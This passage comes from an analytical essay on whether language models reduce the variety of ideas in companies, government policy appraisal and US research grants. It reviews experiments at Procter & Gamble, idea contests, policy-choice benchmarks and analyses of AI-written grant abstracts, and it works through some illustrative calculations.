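The formula assumes, however, that the city recognises its best proposal. If it chose at random, it could expect only an average proposal, and the aided pool would always be better. If it got only half of the possible gain from choosing, the unaided pool would need more than 150 ideas to be better. This agrees with Almirall and Tucci's simulation, in which variety was worth most to firms that could judge what suited them. An office with little time to read proposals therefore gives up less by using the model than one that evaluates each properly.

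March's 1991 paper contains a similar argument about competition between organisations. March treated an organisation's performance as a random draw and asked how likely it was to come first. A higher average is enough to beat a single rival more often than not. When there are many rivals, at least one will probably have an exceptional result, so the organisation needs one too, and variance matters more and the average less. Learning that raises the average and makes results more predictable can therefore help an organisation against a few competitors and hurt it against many.

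The relevant number of ideas also depends on whether we consider one city or many. Suppose a hundred cities each collect five proposals. With the numbers in the table, the expected quality of each city's best proposal is higher with the model, at 1.236 compared with 1.163. But if the same model advises every city, and the correlation of 0.6 also holds across cities, the best of all 500 proposals has an expected quality of 2.42 with the model and 3.04 without it. Other cities could have copied the better unaided proposal, but no single city has a reason to count its absence as a loss.

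Companies have a further reason to care about their rivals' ideas. If nine manufacturers all launched a Build-a-Breeze Castle, they would have to share its buyers, whereas a city's congestion charge works just as well if another city has one.

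## Product development in companies

Professional product developers know what their factories can make, what customers complain about and which earlier ideas failed. This knowledge might keep their ideas varied when they use a model. A model might even add variety by suggesting ideas from outside their speciality.

In 2024, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues tested this at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) describes their one-day online workshops, where research and commercial staff worked on real problems from their own business units. One problem was how to persuade people who had never tried a certain form of product to use it routinely. The journal version, published in 2026, covers 791 participants.

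Procter & Gamble normally starts a new product with a very small team of research and commercial staff. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore assigned people at random to work alone or in a pair of one researcher and one commercial colleague. About half of each group got a tool built on GPT-4 and an hour's training. Everyone wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, knowing that the best proposals would go to the heads of their business units. Twenty-two students and recent graduates in business and engineering scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had used AI. The company had given money to Harvard Business School, where some of the paper's authors work, and four of the authors are Procter & Gamble employees.

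| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share that reached the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | 0.245 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.373 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.392 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. But Procter & Gamble already works in pairs, so the most relevant comparison for the company is between pairs with AI and pairs without it. Pairs with AI did only about 0.15 standard deviations better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reached the top tenth almost three times as often as people working alone without AI, but their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant.

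For people working alone, AI improved the average proposal more clearly than it increased the number of outstanding ones. The share of proposals in the top tenth rose from 5.8 to 7.7 per cent. If AI had raised every proposal by the same 0.373 standard deviations, and quality followed a bell curve, the share would have risen to about 11.5 per cent. The shortfall is within the margin of error, but it fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that access to a model did little for the strongest writers.

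### Wider search or fewer kinds of proposal

The raters also scored each proposal on a scale from 1 (commercial) to 7 (technical). Among people working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions, such as a change to the product itself, and commercial staff leaned towards market-focused ones, such as a new way to present it. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

Pairs' proposals also changed with AI. Without it, they clustered around either a technical or a commercial approach, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues think reflects the view of whichever partner had more influence. With AI, they formed a single cluster between the two. The bimodality coefficient is about 0.556 for a flat distribution, and higher values suggest two peaks. The change was moderate, from 0.564 without AI, only just above that level, to 0.482 with it.

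Dell'Acqua and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that people search more widely. By March's definition, a commercial manager who proposes a change to a product's formula is exploring, even if any chemist at the company could have suggested it. But the same results could mean that a company now receives one kind of proposal where it used to receive two.

A little arithmetic separates these readings. Suppose there are equal numbers of research and commercial staff, whose average scores on the scale are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and that the standard deviation within each group is $s$. The variance of the whole pool is then

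$$s^2 + \left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

If research staff average 5, commercial staff average 3 and $s$ is 1, the variance is 2, and half of it comes from the difference between the groups. If AI moves both averages to 4, that half disappears. The pool then stays as varied as before only if $s$ rises to 1.41, meaning that people within each group propose a wider range of things. If $s$ stays at 1, the pool loses half its variance, although every proposal looks more balanced. The two groups become indistinguishable in both cases.

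Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that proposals from people with AI still spanned the range from commercial to technical, which favours the first reading. But they base this on comparing graphs, and the scale measures only how commercial or technical a proposal is. Two balanced proposals for a razor could be very different or identical.

In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also used embedding distance to compare the meaning of the proposals. Proposals written with AI were notably more alike than those written without it, and GPT-4o's answers to the same problems with no human help were much more alike still. The assisted proposals were closer to the unassisted ones than to the model's own, so the staff had changed what the model gave them. But in many of the assisted proposals, the model had written more than three quarters of the sentences. People who kept any of its sentences had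 sent it an average of 18.7 prompts, which suggests that they steered it a good deal.

Some of the similarity measured by embedding distance may come from a shared writing style. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, and the model wrote much of the extra text. Counting separate product concepts, as Meincke and colleagues did for the toys, would show how much of the similarity was in the ideas.

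The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports the finding about similar proposals in an endnote, which leaves open how that similarity affects a company's innovation. The main text addresses the concern about homogenisation with a different measure, the spread of quality, which AI did not reduce. But similar proposals can still vary widely in quality, just as five versions of the same razor can range from poor to excellent.

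### Five ideas and the choice among them

The spread of quality is still useful for estimating how good a company's best idea will be. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could examine writing ideas and choosing among them separately because everyone had to write exactly five ideas before choosing one. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, while the gap between a person's or pair's best and worst ideas stayed about the same.

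In the formula for the best idea in a pool, that gap reflects $\text{sd}\sqrt{1-\rho}$, the part of quality that varies from idea to idea. If AI raises the average without changing this part, as it seems to have done at Procter & Gamble, the aided pool is ahead at every size. In the invented example, it was ahead only in pools of seven or fewer.

This is the best evidence so far against the worry about lost variety, but it has two limitations. The gap concerns five ideas from one person or pair, and ideas from hundreds of colleagues who use the same tool may share more strengths and weaknesses than unaided ideas would. The scores are also noisy. Differences between the final proposals accounted for only about 45 per cent of the variation in their scores, and the rest came from the raters. If the scores for the initial ideas were as noisy, the noise would have added the same spread to every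 group and could have hidden some narrowing.

AI seems to have made people worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, and people with AI about 37 per cent, while a random choice would have been right 20 per cent of the time. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model's praise may have made people too confident in their first ideas, or that people understood the ideas less deeply when a model had helped to produce them. The second explanation seems more likely, because people who used AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth.

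### A global crowd against GPT-4

Companies sometimes run public contests to get ideas from outside their staff. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2023) compared entries to such a contest with GPT-4's answers to the same challenge. The researchers asked for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to eliminate waste by reusing resources. Each entrant received $10 and the winner $1,000, and 125 of the 310 entries were usable. The researchers then had 300 evaluators who knew or cared about the subject rate a random selection of 54 human and 180 AI solutions.

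The crowd's solutions were more novel on average than GPT-4's (3.51 versus 3.39), but GPT-4's were more valuable (3.52 versus 3.35), where value is the average of environmental and financial benefit. The crowd's solutions also varied more on both scales. GPT-4's solutions were 7.4 percentage points less likely to get the highest rating for novelty, but about equally likely to get the highest ratings for value.

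The spread in ratings can change which source a company should prefer. If value ratings followed bell curves with the measured averages and standard deviations (0.340 for the crowd and 0.228 for GPT-4), the crowd's best idea would overtake GPT-4's once each pool held about eleven ideas. This calculation probably favors the crowd too much, because the crowd's extra spread in value came largely from weak ideas. Its extra spread in novelty included exceptionally novel ideas, so a company that wants the most unusual idea has a better reason to pay for a crowd.

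Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in 2023 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which had suggested that models' ideas would be less varied. Boussioux and colleagues cite it as their reason for running GPT-4 in two ways. In one, separate sessions answered the same prompt independently, as separate contestants would. In the other, a single session produced one solution after another and was told to make each different from those before. Average novelty was 3.30 for the independent sessions and 3.47 for the single session, which was statistically indistinguishable from the crowd's 3.51 and came without a loss of value. The crowd still produced the highest novelty ratings more often, by 5.9 percentage points.

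An office can easily give the model a list of its own earlier answers to avoid, but independent sessions are closer to how offices use models. When fifty employees each open a new conversation, no session includes the answers given in the others.

The journal version of *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) calls the model's answers "human-AI" solutions because people designed the prompts. The label can mislead, because nobody with knowledge of the circular economy worked through each problem with the model the way the staff at Procter & Gamble did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about replacing a crowd with a well-prompted model than about using one to help the crowd.

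The two experiments had opposite results on novelty. At Procter & Gamble, raters gave AI-assisted proposals higher scores for novelty as well as quality. In the other experiment, AI's ideas were less novel than the crowd's. The comparison groups probably explain much of this difference, as they did for the experiments on pools of ideas. Employees who have spent an average of about eleven years in one company may easily miss ideas that are familiar outside it, and a model supplies some of them. A contest that reaches people in many industries already has those ideas and some that the model lacks. A company with an inward-looking team may therefore explore more by using a model, while a company that replaces an open contest with a model may explore less.

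### Searching for uses of AI

Both experiments ended at the proposal stage. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) measured outcomes for whole firms in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

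The startups with the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. The gains in revenue and investment were largest among the top tenth of firms. This is the pattern to expect if the case studies made firms explore more, because exploration is valuable mainly for its occasional big successes.

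Both groups had AI, so the experiment does not compare firms with and without it. The startups that explored more did so because they learned about other companies that had reorganised their work around AI. Firms that had the tools and training but not these examples missed many of the uses that the others found. Narrow use of AI seems to be common. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

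Kim, Kim and Koning use the term *mapping problem* for the difficulty firms have in discovering where in their work AI creates value. The case studies resemble the catalogue in Almirall and Tucci's simulation, because each firm saw several practices and could judge which suited it. As with any shared catalogue, startups that read the same examples may end up with the same uses, and the number of uses each startup found does not show whether this happened. Young startups have few old routines to defend, so a competency trap is less of a danger for them than for a film manufacturer or a transport department.

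### What AI could do for exploration

A technology that made trials cheaper and faster would weaken March's reasons for expecting organisations to neglect exploration. AI might do this by giving people knowledge from outside their field, making prototypes cheaper, and reducing the losses from failure.

The evidence is strongest that AI gives staff knowledge from outside their own specialty. At Procter & Gamble, commercial staff with AI made proposals as technical as those of research staff, with no loss in quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also argue that AI substituted for experience, because staff who rarely developed products did about as well with AI as pairs that included someone who did so regularly. The individual scores support this less well. Among people working alone without AI, staff whose core job included product development averaged 0.010 and the others averaged −0.009, so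 there was almost no difference for AI to remove. AI helped the experienced staff slightly more, by 0.43 standard deviations compared with 0.32. A model that helps experts at least as much as newcomers does not obviously favour unfamiliar work over familiar work, as it would need to for companies to escape the competency trap.

It is also unclear whether the borrowed knowledge was sound. Raters found the assisted proposals about as feasible as the others, but they were reading descriptions, and a chemist might find a problem with a commercial manager's new formula only in the laboratory. Companies still need people who can make such checks, even if the model supplies the idea. Researchers who compared two search tools in a contest on household food waste drew a similar conclusion in *Domain experts are essential for creativity in the algorithmic age*, an article on the Innovation Growth Lab's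 website. They also argue that algorithms for creative tasks should aim for diversity instead of consensus.

When AI makes ideas nearly free, most of the cost of exploring is in judging and testing them. In Boussioux and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 took an average of 27 seconds and 3.7 cents to write each solution, so the $10 paid to one contestant would have bought about 270 of them. Evaluators received about $18 each on average to rate 13 solutions, and almost 17 evaluators rated each solution, so evaluation cost about $24 per solution.

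There is less evidence that prototypes have become cheaper. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a startup that built an AI system to classify jobs, check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. This shows that a small firm can now try something it might once have needed engineers for, but it is a single success, chosen for an article by an institute whose researchers helped to run the experiment. The saving must also depend on the product. A company can test new software in days, but a new nappy still needs materials and trials, and a city cannot quickly build a small, cheap congestion charge.

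The claim that failure has become cheaper is mostly an inference. Startups with the case studies wanted 39.5 per cent less outside capital than the others, which Kim, Kim and Koning see as consistent with lower costs of experimentation. But these startups may also have needed less capital because they were earning more. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that after the release of ChatGPT, American venture capital shifted towards smaller and more frequent investments, and more new firms formed. Investors would behave this way if they expected each attempt to cost less, and making many small bets is a form of exploration. However, more firms do not necessarily produce a wider range of products.

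Cheaper trials and less varied ideas pull in opposite directions. If $n$ prototypes each have an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

As an invented example, suppose $p$, the chance that an idea succeeds, is 10 per cent, and a company has $100,000 to spend on prototypes that cost $50,000 each. It can afford two, and if they test separate ideas, the chance of at least one success is 19 per cent. If AI reduces the cost to $10,000, the company can afford ten, and ten separate ideas raise the chance to 65 per cent. If all ten are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 per cent, which is worse than with the two expensive prototypes. With three separate ideas among the ten, it is 27 per cent.

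## Policy options in government

A company that overlooks a good product may find out when a competitor starts selling it. Government departments rarely have competitors, so a government that wants its officials to look widely before they choose has to write that into its procedures. Britain does this in the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guidance on *appraisal*, which means comparing ways to reach an objective before committing money to one of them. Departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and many English councils have adopted it too. It has four steps:

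1. Officials explain why the government needs to act and set a few measurable objectives. The Treasury prefers outcomes, such as shorter journeys, to outputs, such as a new road, because different outputs may achieve the same outcome.
2. They write a *longlist* of possible options, drawing on research, experts, the people affected, and solutions that other organisations or countries have adopted.
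3. They cut this to a *shortlist* of about five. An option must meet the objectives and a set of *critical success factors*, including affordability, value for money and whether anyone can deliver it. "Business as usual" always stays on the list for comparison.
4. They estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each remaining option and recommend one to ministers.

The Treasury suggests that officials build a longlist by dividing a proposal into scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding, listing choices under each heading, rating them red, amber or green, and combining the ones that are not red. Its worked example is a programme to link five cities by road. Leaving out business as usual, the example has four choices of scope, four of solution, three of delivery, three of implementation and four of funding. These make 576 possible combinations, which the ratings cut to 36. All 576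 are highways because the decision to build roads was made before the choices were listed.

Even a very long longlist can therefore contain only one kind of scheme. The usual shortlist is narrower still. It consists of business as usual, the favourite, a minimal option, and a more and a less ambitious version of the favourite. Officials have to introduce any different kind of scheme when they set the objectives or write the longlist. The Treasury says officials often want to skip the longlist and go straight to detailed analysis.

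### Where officials use language models

*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes tools that are relevant to most of these steps. Redbox summarises policy documents. In a 2024 demonstration, it analysed a paper on problems with the National Grid and summarised ideas for solving them from a report by the energy regulator, which officials could use to start a longlist. Consult groups responses to public consultations. Singapore's officials can generate ideas with Pair Chat, or with Ideathon, which uses several models and lets them adjust how creative the answers are. The Institute expects officials to curate longlists that a model has written. It also warns that models tend to give "standard" answers unless the user pushes them further.

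Summaries can also narrow the options. A department can learn of an unfamiliar scheme through a consultation, but a tool that sorts thousands of responses into themes could hide a proposal that fits none of them.

Official trials have mostly measured time savings and the quality of work rather than the range of policy options considered, and both measures can improve even if every team recommends the same scheme. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 staff given Microsoft's AI assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the trade publication IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. A trial with 1,000 staff at the Department for Business and Trade found the largest savings on written tasks but no evidence of higher productivity, as Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot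 to 3,549 staff and, in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), assessed efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment, found that AI raised quality scores by 17 per cent on a document comprehension task and lowered them by 12 per cent on a data task.

The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* tells staff to check output for bias and misinformation. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh (2026) argue that such checks miss what an answer leaves out. In their example, a chatbot recommends congestion pricing when asked for the best approach to city traffic, but more public transport when asked for one that limits costs for low-income commuters. Both answers are defensible, and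 an official who asked only one of the questions might not notice that its wording had determined the recommendation.

They list "convergence" among the risks and advise teams to treat similar chatbot answers as a sign of shared influence, not consensus. In their model workflow, an official lists the affected groups and the trade-offs before opening the chatbot, so a manager can later see what the chatbot changed. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, similarly want officials to ask at each stage which ideas the model has under-represented, and to look for them elsewhere. Neither set of guidelines reports whether officials who follow it consider more options.

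### Choosing from a ready-made list

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, tested how models choose between policies on homelessness. They wrote 170 dilemmas for non-profit organisations, each with four possible policies. Four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) had forty dilemmas each, and the other ten had no specific city. For each of the 160 local dilemmas, six models picked a favourite policy and ranked all four.

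Excluding the smallest model, which agreed less with the others, any two models made the same first choice about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The full rankings were less alike, with pairs of models scoring between 0.31 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. An official who asks two models only for their top-ranked policy will therefore see less disagreement than one who asks for the whole ranking.

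In a January 2026 revision, Le Coz and colleagues added a second expert for each of three cities, which shows how much experts disagree. Each expert ranked ten local dilemmas, and one expert per city also ranked the ten general ones. The table gives the share of dilemmas with the same first choice.

| Dilemmas | Experts with one another | GPT-4.1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
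| Johannesburg | 50% | 55% |
| South Bend | 20% | 50% |
| No particular city | 33% | 40% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with one another, so a panel that replaced one expert with a model would lose little variety. Replacing all the experts would lose a great deal, even with several different models, because two models made different first choices in only 20 to 30 per cent of the local dilemmas, while two experts did so in 50 to 80 per cent. The size of this gap is uncertain because each pair of experts was compared on ten dilemmas, so one changed answer moves their agreement by ten percentage points.

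When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect people from immediate physical harm, while the experts more often chose ones that help people plan their lives or belong to a community. For people living in their cars in South Bend, GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park, and the expert preferred grants to convert buildings into housing. If every city used GPT-4.1, monitored car parks might become common and nobody would learn whether the grants worked.

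Le Coz and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's and the expert's choices for three Barcelona dilemmas in a simulation of the city, and GPT-4.1's choices met homeless people's needs slightly better. However, they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to predict how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour, so the result partly depends on those predictions.

As in the tests of strategic advice, the models chose from options written for them, here mostly by GPT-4.1 with human review. Le Coz and colleagues argue that ranking policies is a different task from writing them, which is a fair defence of their findings about preferences. But the benchmark cannot show whether an expert would have added a fifth policy that GPT-4.1 did not generate.

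### Writing recommendations and reading the evidence

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers on China's social security system and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts then ranked the three sets of recommendations for each paper without being told who had written them. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The human researchers were usually in between.

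In a paper on delivery riders, the researchers and DeepSeek-R1 each proposed policies that the other missed. DeepSeek-R1 suggested learning from Germany, which exempts people in low-paid "mini-jobs" from social security contributions, and setting up service points at delivery depots. The researchers recommended longer minimum contribution periods for pensions and better outpatient cover. A ministry with both lists would have had more options than with either alone.

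The experts thought that DeepSeek-R1's proposals were innovative and specific but would be expensive and meet resistance. In a British appraisal, affordability and achievability are critical success factors, so some of the model's more original ideas would probably not reach the shortlist. GPT-4o's proposals were often vague. Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did better because of its Chinese training. But unlike GPT-4o, it also reasons at length before answering, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-R1 also converted the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points before the experts saw them. People checked that the meaning was preserved, though some of the reasoning may have been lost.

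A government that saw these rankings might give DeepSeek-R1 to every department. The average recommendation would improve, but every department's list would have the same gaps.

Models can also influence options earlier, when officials use them to find out what existing policies do. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the same instructions for scoring 91 model policies, and then 883 other documents on AI governance, for national security, safety, civil rights, competition and economic resilience. Grok typically put more than 70 per cent of the weight on a single dimension, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals.

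One of the texts was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. All three models classified it as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, but Grok still identified mainly export controls. An agency that relied on Grok to summarise the rule before replacing it might never consider audits as an option.

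Using several models would help here if they were different enough. ChatGPT and Claude behaved alike, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi resembled Grok, so an agency could buy from two companies and still get much the same reading from both. Carvão and colleagues also warn that an update can change a model's behaviour. Peter and colleagues found similar changes when they tested models on climate solutions. Post-training made open models mention nuclear power less often, yet recent commercial models mentioned it much more often and also favoured carbon pricing more. If all departments share one model, an update could shift all their options at once.

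### Improving one proposal step by step

The models in these tests answered in one go. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), by John Hollywood of the American research organisation RAND, describes an attempt to make a model search instead. The method imitates *metaheuristics*, algorithms that look for a good solution by repeatedly changing the current one. The prompt contained the policy's objectives, the limits on resources, and descriptions of virtual stakeholders for the model to play. In these roles, the model evaluated a draft and suggested improvements. It then accepted the suggestions that better satisfied the requirements overall, rewrote the draft, and repeated the process.

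RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) tested this on a strategy to reduce violent crime. The draft was much more detailed and followed the evidence much more closely than one from a single request. Hollywood calls the project a very small pilot and considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

The method improves a proposal but may not produce a different one. Suppose the first draft of a city's traffic plan is to retime the signals. A virtual shopkeeper asks for longer loading times, a virtual bus company asks for priority at junctions, and the signal plan improves with each round. A congestion charge would at first displease several of these virtual stakeholders, so a rule that accepts only improvements would reject it. The simulated firms that could change only one decision at a time got stuck in the same way. Many metaheuristics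 sometimes accept a worse solution to avoid this, and officials could also start the search from several different drafts.

The Treasury's own method has a milder form of this weakness. Officials rate solutions against the scope they already prefer, and ways of delivering them against both the preferred scope and solution. If they first choose to tackle only one congested road, a charge for the whole city centre will seem unsuitable. Keeping the options rated amber lets officials reconsider such schemes.

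Virtual stakeholders may be more useful for widening a discussion among people. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and contributed the views of absent groups. Participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions.

### When agreement looks like evidence

A narrower range of proposals might do more harm in government than in business because nobody in a department profits from a rare success. A company keeps much of the profit from an exceptional product, but other cities can copy a city's successful trial without sharing the blame for its failed ones. Departments therefore have good reason to want reliably decent proposals, which AI models tend to help them produce, even if the country would gain more from a few unusual trials.

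Loss of variety is also harder to notice in government. A department has no rival to show it what it missed, and a scheme that nobody tries leaves no results to compare. Public bodies already borrow from one another, with the Treasury's encouragement, so similar plans in ten cities would not look suspicious and might even be taken as independent evidence that the plan is sound.

A small calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a scheme is as likely as not to be the right one, and an independent assessment recommends it 60 per cent of the time if it is right and 40 per cent of the time if it is wrong. After $n$ independent recommendations, the odds that it is right are

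$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{n}.$$

If five cities reached the same conclusion independently, the odds would be 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 per cent. If all five had accepted one model's answer, $n$ would be 1 and the probability 60 per cent, although the five reports would look the same in both cases.

The Institute for Government points out that ministers can now use tools like Redbox to learn about a topic for themselves, which could help them challenge their officials. But if a minister checks advice with the same model that helped write it, the minister's agreement is little extra evidence that the advice is sound.

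Government has sources of variety that companies lack. Opposition parties and pressure groups want to find what a department overlooked, and a new minister may reject the department's favourite option on principle. Much also depends on how departments borrow ideas. Almirall and Tucci simulated firms and found that those comparing several sources kept more variety than those copying a leader. They advise policymakers to encourage such comparison and to track how many options organisations produce, as well as how widely the popular ones spread. A city could follow this advice by examining how London's and Stockholm's congestion charges differ before deciding which to copy.

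### Typical elsewhere, new to the department

All of this assumes that officials would otherwise have searched widely. A department that would have skipped the longlist, as the Treasury says many are tempted to do, might have compared its favourite scheme with little besides doing nothing. If it asked a model a single question, it would get half a dozen established alternatives and could read about experience with them elsewhere. Seriously considering any of them would be exploration for that department. The German mini-jobs in DeepSeek-R1's list show how a model can introduce officials to a policy from another country.

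A longer list helps only if officials seriously consider the options on it. Officials can easily use a model to fill a longlist with plausible schemes, reject them all in an afternoon and recommend what the department wanted from the start. The appraisal would look more thorough, but the city would learn no more about night deliveries than if nobody had listed them.

Models are less useful when the relevant knowledge is unpublished. The Institute for Government gives the example of hospital efficiency, where a policy's success can depend on how staff currently game the rules. It also worries that officials will learn less about their subject, because they learn it by gathering and summarising evidence, which models now do for them. If that happens, a department could get longer lists of policy options while its staff become worse at judging them.

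Nobody appears to have measured the variety of options in real policy papers before and after officials began to use language models. The closest study, by Peter and colleagues, tested only models. A direct study seems feasible in Britain, because the Treasury requires officials to record which options they considered and why they rejected some of them. Researchers could count the distinct solutions in these records and compare teams that received an AI assistant with similar teams that did not. The comparison would have to account for staff without a licence who used public chatbots, and for changes in the Treasury's guidance during the same period.

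## Research proposals and public grants in the United States

Agencies that fund science keep records of the proposals researchers submit, the ones the agency chooses, and the resulting papers, which give an idea of how good the choices were. Nobody has yet compared records of this kind for policy papers. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines AI use at all three stages at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences and engineering.

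Failed proposals are normally confidential, but Qian and colleagues obtained every proposal, including failed and pending ones, that two large research universities had sent to NSF and NIH with a requested start date from 2021 to 2025. There were about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They also used the public abstracts of all 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards that started in those years. They analysed only the abstracts, so they would have missed an unusual method described only in the body of a proposal.

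### Estimating how much a model wrote

Nobody recorded which applicants had used a language model, so the researchers estimated it from vocabulary. For each agency they took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again in full. Words such as "crucial" became more common, and plain words such as "work" became rarer. If $P$ describes the words in human sentences and $Q$ those in rewritten ones, a set of new abstracts should look like a mixture of the two:

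$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\,Q.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of sentences that a model wrote or changed. In an invented example, "crucial" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences, 8 per cent of rewritten ones and 2.4 per cent of this year's sentences. Then $\alpha$ is about 20 per cent, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. The real method finds the $\alpha$ that best fits the frequencies of many words at once.

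The estimates were flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that they had reached about 8 to 20 per cent by 2025, depending on the agency and on whether the abstracts came from proposals or awards. The same paper found a share of about 20 per cent among Japanese projects funded in fiscal 2026. Individual American abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one centred on an $\alpha$ of roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

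A high $\alpha$ shows that a proposal's wording resembles a model's, not that its ideas came from one. A scientist who asked ChatGPT for a research topic and wrote the proposal alone would have an $\alpha$ near zero, while one who used it only to correct the English might have a high $\alpha$. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only one way of using the technology.

In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted 68 words and phrases typical of language models across 221,425 funded abstracts. By mid-2026 their frequency had fallen well below its peak at NSF but was still rising at NIH. Naser could not tell whether NSF applicants used AI less, used newer models that write differently, or had learned which words to avoid.

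### Distance from last year's awards

Qian and colleagues measured how *distinctive* an abstract was by calculating its average embedding distance from every abstract that the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each year, so one at the 90th percentile was farther from the previous year's awards than 90 per cent of the others.

With every vector scaled to length 1, the average distance of an abstract $a$ from the previous year's awards $b_1, \dots, b_n$ simplifies to

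$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - a \cdot b_i) = 1 - a \cdot \bar{b},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average of the awards' vectors. The score therefore depends only on how close an abstract is to the centre of everything the agency funded. A near-copy of last year's one grant on an obscure deep-sea worm could count as distinctive, because the worm is far from the centre.

A new combination of two large fields could count as conventional. If an agency spent half its money on ocean chemistry and half on robotics, and the two fields had unrelated vectors, an ordinary proposal in either field would be at a distance of 0.5. A proposal for a robot that analyses seawater, halfway between the fields, would be at 0.29, so it would look less distinctive even if nobody had ever proposed such a robot. At Procter & Gamble, AI moved proposals towards the middle between technical and commercial approaches, so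 this could happen with grants too.

Qian and colleagues also measured how far each proposal was from the same scientist's proposals of the previous two years, and found no relationship with AI involvement. Scientists who had used a model to bring in an unfamiliar field should have moved away from their earlier work, so this result makes that use less likely. It also counts against the hope that language models are already helping scientists explore subjects new to them, at least at these two universities.

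### Comparing scientists with themselves

People who use language models heavily may differ from people who don't. They may be younger, busier or in more crowded fields, and any of these could affect how conventional their proposals are. Qian and colleagues dealt with this through *investigator fixed effects*, which give every scientist a separate baseline. Their equation was

$$y = \beta\alpha + \delta \log(\text{funding}) + \mu_{\text{year}} + \phi_{\text{field}} + \eta_{\text{investigator}} + \varepsilon,$$

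where $y$ is the outcome, such as distinctiveness, $\beta$ is the association they wanted to estimate, and $\varepsilon$ is what the equation leaves unexplained.

In an invented example, a cell biologist submits two proposals. One has an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent and is at the 62nd percentile for distinctiveness, and the other has an $\alpha$ of 25 per cent and is at the 57th. The equation uses that five-point difference. A colleague who always relies on a model and always proposes conventional work adds nothing to the estimate of $\beta$, because their proposals don't vary.

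The table shows what went with moving from low AI involvement (the 25th percentile of $\alpha$) to high involvement (the 75th).

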